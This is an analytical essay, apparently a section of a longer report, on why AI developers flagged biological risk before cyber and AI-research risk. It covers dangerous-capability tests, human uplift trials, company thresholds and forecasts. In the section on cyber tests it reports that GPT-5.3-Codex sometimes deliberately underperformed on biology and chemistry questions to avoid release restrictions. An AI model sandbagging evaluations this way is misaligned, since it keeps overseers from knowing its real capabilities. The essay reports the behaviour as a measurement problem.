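### Why passing a test can tell us so little

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 LessWrong post, points out that most tests for dangerous capabilities, including Anthropic's, are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. This could affect the order in which risks were flagged even if models were equally dangerous in every field.

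Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous in biology and the same chance that it is dangerous in cyber. It tests the model with biology questions and a cyber range. A dangerous model would pass either test 95% of the time. A harmless model would pass the biology questions 60% of the time, because it could know the answers and still be unable to get a beginner through the whole process. It would pass the cyber range only 10% of the time, because completing a simulated attack is much closer to completing a real one.

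If the model passes the biology questions, the chance that it is dangerous is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 28%. The table gives the other results. All of these numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real model.

| Test | Chance of danger before the test | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 20% | 3% | 28% |
| Cyber range | 20% | 1% | 70% |

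If a model passed the biology questions and failed the cyber range, the developer would put the chance of danger at 28% in biology and 1% in cyber. A cautious developer would flag the model only for biology, even though it had been equally worried about both at the start and had learned very little about biology from the test. OpenAI was in roughly this position in July 2025, when ChatGPT agent beat the average human score on virology questions but failed both cyber ranges.

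Saturation makes this worse, because once every new model passes a test, it no longer produces fails, which were the only really informative results. Developers can respond with harder questions, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench, but a model that fails a very hard test isn't necessarily safe. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that companies were starting to set their thresholds for concern too high. Some real virologists with the skill to do significant harm would score below them. In the example, if only half of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones passed a harder test, a model that failed would still have a 12% chance of being dangerous.

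Cyber exercises saturate too. In July 2025, OpenAI replaced its capture-the-flag set with a new one on which models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower, and by the following February it was reporting results only for the professional level. But cyber testers could also move from single exercises to more realistic tests on whole networks. In biology, the next step after written questions is a study of people working in a laboratory.

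### Epoch AI's critique of the biological tests

In June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4, two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

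Much of the evidence came from automatically graded questions, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had saturated most of the public ones. Ho and Berg considered the VCT, which was not yet saturated, much more informative than the others because it covers practical problems in virology. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. The errors in ProtocolQA were introduced into published protocols, so a real attacker could look up the correct version.

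Ho and Berg's other main complaint was that Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme for its planning trial or explain why it set the danger level at an uplift of five times. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a model would have had to raise scores to 125% to reach that level. This would have been impossible if scores were capped at 100%, but Ho and Berg could not tell whether they were.

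Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but doubted that this explained everything the companies left out, such as how hard testers had tried to bring out a model's abilities. Outsiders also could not compare companies. For example, they could not know how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, though Ho and Berg thought the two companies' models were about equally capable. Companies also have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result means more work and more restrictions.

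None of the published tests measured manual skill or looked closely at how an attacker would get access to a laboratory. People who doubt that AI could lead to a biological attack tend to see these as the main obstacles.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding ASL-3 protections. The tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but they had made the danger plausible, and better evidence did not exist. One can accept almost all of the critique and still support the flag. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that Anthropic's uplift limits are confusing but treats the planning trial as evidence that models give beginners meaningful help.

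Others disagree about what the tests should measure. Ho and Berg had already noted that virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that testers should worry less about beginners, since models will probably make experts dangerous first. That may be true, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 thresholds were about people with basic training, so a test of experts could not have settled whether a model had reached those thresholds.

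The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, holds that no single test can settle whether a model poses a biological danger. It recommends that companies combine several kinds of evidence, but admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. This leaves a lot to judgement and makes it hard for a company to say that it has ruled the danger out.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials avoid some of these problems by testing people with and without a model. RAND, a research organisation, published an early example in January 2024. Its participants planned biological attacks on paper, some with the help of one of two language models. Compared with plans made without a model, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher. But both models were public versions that refused some requests, so the study could not show how much a model without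 safeguards would have helped.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, in which some participants used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Both experts and students did slightly better with the model, but chance could explain the difference. But according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critical post from later that year, OpenAI reported that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack.

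Anthropic's 2025 planning trial found a much larger effect, this time for people without expertise. Participants who used Claude 4 models also made substantially fewer critical errors than the internet-only group. Anthropic called this an important update to the earlier research.

Only two of the trials took place in a laboratory. Anthropic's eight-person pilot in 2024 was too small to be conclusive, and its internet-only group did so well that Claude had little room to improve on it. Anthropic then helped pay for a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, alongside Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported the results in February 2026.

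| Trial | Participants | Task | Effect of using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 36 people, from novices to experts | Plan an attack on paper | Minimal and not significant |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Work out on paper how to create a biological threat | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people | Carry out basic laboratory protocols | No evidence of uplift |
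| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 people | Write a plan in up to two days | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

The models of 2025 helped people substantially with planning but made little measurable difference to their laboratory work. The two results come from different people doing different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But a company that had results only from the planning trial could easily have overestimated the danger.

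### The eight-week laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks, which included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used a model.

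Four people with models completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five without. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues designed another analysis and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

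This was much less than people had expected. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result.

The trial is the closest thing we have to a check on Anthropic's flag, because Claude Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use, with its filters for dangerous content turned off. The results make a very large uplift for beginners unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

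The trial might have overestimated the danger because participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, and because they did not have to join the separate tasks into a complete project. It might have underestimated the danger because a real attacker might be more motivated and have more than eight weeks. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment could help a model identify what went wrong. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

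*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered another explanation for the low success rate. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right materials at a computer before starting work in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the laboratory stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

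The models had often given the beginners in the trial wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Their analysis also casts doubt on the question sets. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their high scores on questions about this kind of task, but high scores did not ensure that a beginner could get correct advice.

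This trial could not have informed the first flags, because its results came nine months after Anthropic's and seven months after OpenAI's. It cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, but METR reports that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a faster assessment, based largely on question sets, that took 18 days from first access to final report and ended four days before OpenAI released the model. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests can be trusted. Until such trials run regularly, a developer that has to decide within weeks will usually lack good laboratory evidence.

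### What cyber tests miss

A model can clearly fail a cyber test, but the failure is convincing evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed. When OpenAI first flagged a model for cyber risk, it listed the weaknesses of its three main tests.

| Test | What it leaves out, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | Planning and running a whole campaign, deceiving people, hiding among normal activity and adapting to an opponent. The exercises have pre-scripted solutions and test isolated skills |
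| CVE-Bench | Flaws outside web applications, including those in operating systems, which can be more useful to attackers |
| Cyber ranges | Well-defended targets with active monitoring, and the clutter of a network that people really use |

Most of these gaps make the tests easier than real attacks, so they mainly make a pass less convincing. Simulations can also contain mistakes. In two of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found a logging service that accidentally exposed secret information, and used it instead of the intended route. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. Finding an unplanned weakness is a real hacking skill, though, so the original results were still some evidence of ability.

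Other gaps in testing make a model's failure less conclusive. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, it warned that its results were a lower bound, because better tools or more effort might reveal abilities its testers had missed. Most of its tests also required the model to work alone. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A model that did nine-tenths of an attack and needed a person for the rest would fail a cyber range but could still be very useful to an attacker. Jackson and colleagues criticise developers for setting cyber thresholds that rely on such tests or on narrow scenarios and have little connection to real-world evidence.

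Criminals and spies attack computer systems all the time, so companies can observe how much models help the attackers. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and no one would want to wait for such attacks to happen in order to measure the risk.

A failed test is even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model was not trying. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did worse on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, it counts open refusals as correct answers, but this doesn't help when a model gives a wrong answer on purpose. If deliberate failure became common, developers would have trouble ruling out danger in any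 field.

### Early warnings or false alarms?

Measurement probably contributed to the early biological flags, mainly because developers could not rule out the danger. Human baselines made biological ability easier to notice, but tests using them could not show whether a beginner would succeed. In cyber, OpenAI had a test that its models clearly failed until autumn 2025. Its results for AI research were similarly clear, and it could still rule out a High rating there in February 2026.

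However, this can't explain the exact timing of the flags, because a developer whose tests leave it in doubt still has to decide how much doubt to accept. OpenAI's biology questions were no better at ruling out danger in April 2025, when it released o3 without a flag, than in July, when it did flag a model. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its CBRN alert threshold despite high scores on biology questions, by asking how much the model's answers would add to what an attacker could already find.

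It is harder to say whether the early flags were false alarms. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners much better at laboratory work. SecureBio, which has no obvious reason to play down biological risk, wrote in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that "AI cyber capabilities came first". On that view, the flags came in the opposite order to the abilities. But SecureBio considers biological ability harder to observe and measure than cyber ability, so a dangerous model might not be obvious even to specialists.

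A false alarm in this sense need not have been a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI said only that they could not rule out the danger, and a later trial with a modest result does not make that statement wrong. Even a clearly positive result would have been hard to interpret, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

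Biological tests are starting to look more like cyber ranges. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by the company Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. A model can visibly fail such a test, which might make some kinds of danger easier to rule out. But the simulation doesn't include a beginner working in a laboratory, and the biological thresholds of 2025 were mostly about beginners.

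## Did developers look for biological risk first?

Developers can only flag a danger they track. They have to define a threshold, build tests for it and, if they want to release a flagged model, have safeguards ready. If they did this for biology before they did it for cyber and AI research, the biological flags could have come first even if models became dangerous in all three areas at the same time.

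### Biology in the early policies

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that he expected the danger of large-scale misuse, particularly in biology, to arise in roughly two to three years (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He treated the control of highly autonomous systems as a longer-term problem.

Anthropic had spent six months studying biology with outside experts and found that models could fill in some of the harder steps towards a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. It knew less about cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, where Amodei said only that the company suspected similar misuse might be possible. Anthropic kept the details of the biology study private, and Amodei mentioned no comparable study of cyber in his testimony, so we can't tell whether one would have been equally worrying.

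Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 for biological risk 22 months after Amodei's forecast, slightly earlier than he had predicted. But Amodei was predicting something his own company would help decide. A company that expects biological danger will test and prepare for it, which makes a biological flag more likely.

In the first version of its safety policy, published that September, Anthropic (2023) called biological weapons its "first area of effort" and said it planned to work with cyber experts in the near future. It had chosen to focus on the catastrophes that it thought were most likely to arise first and that it could design reasonable tests for. If that judgement was right, its decision to start with biology was partly a result of what models were becoming able to do, rather than a separate cause of the flags.

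However, the most precise test in the policy was for autonomy. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic had no such pass mark for biology because it was still developing its biology tests.

The autonomy threshold was also fairly easy to reach. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass any given task 65% of the time, and would have about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five. Anthropic made the test lenient on purpose, so it would get a warning before a model became dangerous.

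In October 2023, the US government singled out biology in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also commissioned a study of how AI could increase biological risks and started work on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

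But the lower limit applied to specialised models trained on data such as DNA sequences, not to chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT. Companies building large general-purpose models had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and on self-replication. So by the end of 2023 the government was asking about all three kinds of risk. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so it did not require any of the later flags. A later order, 14409, deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

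OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, rated cyber and autonomy on the same four-step scale as CBRN. Biology stood apart by 2025 because companies had largely agreed on what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum compared six company policies in May 2025, and all of them covered help to people with little expertise, though the details differed. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert be able to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, while Microsoft's High level covered meaningful help to someone with a scientific or technical education.

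Developers had no similar agreement on cyber risk. They differed on whether to look for help to attackers or for automation, and Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. A company can justify a flag more easily when other companies would recognise the danger, so the agreement on biological risk may have made developers readier to act on it.

Anthropic reviewed the industry's published safety frameworks in July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk. This is limited evidence that developers put biological risk first, because a framework can cover many risks, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also had cyber thresholds.

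### Safeguards that were ready in time

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before it might need them, and it expected to have to improve them through use. Its earlier plans for ASL-3 had already focused on CBRN misuse. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic put its new filters on Sonnet 3.7 and paid outsiders to look for ways around them.

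Anthropic had planned to protect its next top model, Opus 4, before it had the model's final test results. This made it much easier to flag the model as a precaution. Without working safeguards, the company would have had to delay Opus 4 or argue that it was safe enough to release without them.

Suppose a developer should flag a model when the probability of danger exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of safeguards and L is the loss they would prevent. If L is 100 and running the safeguards costs 1, the threshold is 1%. If the safeguards are not ready and the delay costs another 9, the threshold rises to 10%. These numbers are assumed, but a company in that position would have a strong incentive to interpret unclear results as reassuring.

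But readiness can't be the whole reason Anthropic flagged a model. It released Claude Sonnet 4 without the same safeguards, even though they were available, so the test results still determined which model it flagged.

OpenAI prepared for biological risk about six months before it prepared for cyber risk. As Axios noted, it warned of coming biological risks in June 2025 and gave ChatGPT agent a High rating for them in July. It issued a similar warning about cyber risk in December and first flagged a model for it in February 2026. Safeguards were in place by the time of each flag, and the two warnings were nearly as far apart as the two flags.

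OpenAI probably prepared for cyber risk late, and flagged it late, because its models had only just become good at hacking. The December warning came a month after their capture-the-flag scores rose sharply. OpenAI was also not ready to offer full access to GPT-5.3-Codex through its API, but it restricted the model and flagged it anyway.

Developers could also reuse some of their work on biological safeguards for cyber risk. The Frontier Model Forum's list of protections against biological misuse includes training a model to refuse, monitoring its inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious patterns of use and releasing a model in stages. None of these methods is specific to biology, though others are, such as removing pathogen research from the training data or helping DNA suppliers screen their orders. A company that already had monitors and access controls for biology could have built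 on them, but it would still have had to decide which cyber requests to block.

### What forecasters expected

If the order of the flags had been obvious in advance, people outside the companies should have predicted it. Between the end of November 2024 and January 20, 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts of developments in 2025 from 421 people, many of them fairly new to working in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median probability that each of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise.

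| Risk | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Cyber | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

The forecasters estimated cyber's chance of reaching Medium. Biology was already at Medium, so they estimated its chance of reaching High, which is much harder. Their higher estimate for cyber therefore doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was a more urgent danger than biology. The only fair comparison is between CBRN and persuasion, and they thought persuasion was somewhat more likely to reach High.

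Epoch AI reports that many forecasters doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons, but its conclusion that they were wrong seems too strong. OpenAI's first biological flags were precautionary, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable benefit. The forecasters underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise a flag, but they may have been more accurate about what the models could do.

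Even the outcome is open to dispute. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) planned to leave the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk unresolved because OpenAI had changed its categories that April. A High rating under the old framework covered all four kinds of threat, while the new framework tracked only biological and chemical ones.

The forecasters also underestimated progress in cyber. They expected the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, to rise from 35% to 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. OpenAI's own forecast was better. In February 2025 the company predicted a High biological rating, which came five months later.

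In the play-money prediction market *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, traders bet on whether Anthropic's first ASL-3 model would qualify because of misuse rather than autonomy. By October 2025, traders put the chance at 90%. Anthropic had already flagged Opus 4 by then, so this price is not evidence that traders foresaw the order. The question was still open because it required Anthropic to find that a model actually qualified, and the company had said only that it could not rule this out. The question also counted both biology and cyber as misuse, so the price does not show which of them traders expected first.

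### Cyber and autonomy were not neglected

Anthropic tested for autonomy as early as it tested for biological risk. By September 2023, it had evaluated a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risk and had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test the model's autonomy. The model was below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold in both areas. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for cyber and autonomy capabilities in 2024, and the model did poorly on those tests.

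The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models from many companies, saw similar results in cyber. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024, and more recent models succeed about 50% of the time. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. It tested for cyber ability throughout this period, and for most of it found that models were not very good at these tasks.

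Neglect therefore can't explain the early negative results, but developers might still have tested cyber less thoroughly or used the wrong tests. Google's experience suggests that the way developers tested mattered, because its alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro rested largely on a new test of the skills that human attackers need. OpenAI's main cyber tests had the model working alone, so they might have missed the kind of help to human attackers that Google was looking for.

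This argument is weaker for AI research. Anthropic had done most of the preparation. It had a threshold, tests with preset scores and, from May 2025, the ASL-3 security that crossing the threshold would require. Anthropic did not flag Opus 4 for AI research because the model clearly fell short on the tests.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, could have led to a cyber flag. It applied ASL-3 to any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, including by making attacks cheaper. It also named cyber and CBRN as areas where Anthropic would define the danger more exactly, but of the two, Anthropic later did so only for CBRN. The version in force when Anthropic launched Opus 4 set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, and listed cyber as an area to keep assessing.

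Anthropic kept testing for cyber risk. Its August 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers a slightly improved model, has separate sections on CBRN, autonomy and cyber evaluations. But Anthropic had no cyber threshold for a model to cross, however well it did on the tests.

A formal threshold would probably not have changed much in May 2025, because Opus 4's results on hacking exercises were far from showing that it could cause a catastrophe. It might have made a difference later that year, when Anthropic discovered that a state-sponsored group had used AI for most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A threshold based on help to attackers would have required the company to decide whether its models had reached it.

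Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold explains only why it raised no formal cyber flag in 2025. OpenAI had thresholds for both cyber and AI self-improvement when it flagged ChatGPT agent, but it still flagged biological risk first.

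## Do the flags of 2026 fit the explanations?

Explaining the order of the first flags after the fact is easy, so a harder test of the five explanations is whether they also fit what happened next. Anthropic and OpenAI have a second, higher set of thresholds for greater dangers. In 2026 their models came close to several of these, and this time cyber came first.

### The upper thresholds

OpenAI calls its upper threshold Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. A model is Critical in cyber if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. It is also Critical in cyber if it can plan and carry out new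 kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are now CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of rare experts. Anthropic says the scarcity of these experts is what limits the development of new weapons.

The lower biological thresholds mostly concern giving more people an ability that experts already have, while the upper ones concern creating something new. An explanation that works for the first flags may therefore not work for flags at the upper thresholds.

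| Explanation for the first flags | Prediction for biology and cyber at the upper tier | Prediction for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Biology is rich in written knowledge | Biology loses its lead, because nobody has written down how to make a new threat or exploit an unknown flaw | None |
| Biological thresholds require less long-horizon execution | Biology first, because advice to an expert can be enough. Cyber follows when models can carry out long attacks | A flag when models can finish long research tasks |
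| Developers are more cautious about biology | Biology first, on doubtful evidence | None |
| Biological danger is harder to rule out | Biology first if doubt is enough for a flag, cyber first if the developer wants proof | A flag when models stop clearly failing realistic tests |
| Developers looked for biological risk first | Biology loses its lead once developers have thresholds and tests in every area | None |

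The prediction about long-horizon execution follows from OpenAI's definitions of Critical. A model that only advises an expert could reach Critical in biology, while both ways to reach it in cyber require the model to work alone. If advising is easier than working alone, biology should have come first again. The measurement explanation fits either order, so it is hard to refute.

### Claude Mythos and the turn to cyber

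In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave access to only a handful of organisations. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributed the decision to cyber risk, since anyone with a credit card could have used the model to attack unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Mowshowitz, no developer had initially withheld a new model from the public entirely since OpenAI did so with GPT-2, a much weaker early language model.

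This was a stronger step than Anthropic took with its biological flag of 2025, when it still released Claude Opus 4 for general sale, with extra protections. But no formal threshold triggered the stronger step. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists conclusions under its safety policy for only two areas: autonomy risks, and chemical and biological risks.

Less than three months later, in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. It sells the model as Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse in cyber and biology, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The underlying model was no less capable of attacks, but the company could release Fable 5 because it had built better safeguards.

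### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover vulnerabilities and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, did much better.

| Test | Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
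| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Completing a long, multi-stage attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI also had its own security experts direct Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended. The experts could supervise for safety and check results but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, though the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

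Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but the score was less informative than it looked because OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

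The evidence leaves some doubt about the rating. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the successes it describes from its own expert tests involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether these successes, along with the other results, were enough to meet the threshold.

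### Biology stays below the upper thresholds

OpenAI's High rating in biology was still precautionary in September 2026, 14 months after the company first gave one. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought models might have saturated two of those three. It scored 45% on the fourth test, which covered common laboratory protocols, below the warning level of 54%, even when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI said further laboratory trials with people might change its conclusion.

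To check for Critical ability, OpenAI used four tests in which a model had to predict the results of real experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Warning level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which versions of a virus shell will assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well virus proteins match different host cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
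| How a virus and its bacterial host evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach the warning level on any of these, and it did little better than Sol on most of those where the two were compared. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical. But OpenAI had trouble setting the warning levels for the three new tests, based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them all preliminary.

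Anthropic found the decision harder. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards.

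The November evidence on Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

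Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have changed its mind. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would detect a dangerous model in advance, because each new model looks only slightly better than the last.

### OpenAI's first flag for AI research

Astra was below High in AI self-improvement in September. It solved 32 of 41 real problems that had each taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to debug, better than Sol but still under OpenAI's warning level. It was also good at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI noted that this does not show it can design and run the training of a frontier model.

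That changed two and a half months later. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and rated Astra High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). This was OpenAI's first autonomy flag, 16 months after its first biological one. The smaller Sol was below High.

Anthropic raised no such flag for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it launched the same month. METR (2026) had limited access to the model in September, before its release. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Mowshowitz thought that, given this estimate, Anthropic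 should have treated its threshold for AI research as crossed.

The two companies may have reached different conclusions because they used different thresholds. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Anthropic looks for either a model that could substitute for its research staff or a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. A model could easily meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's.

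| Date in 2026 | Model | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Safeguards on the public version | Well below Anthropic's engineers |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
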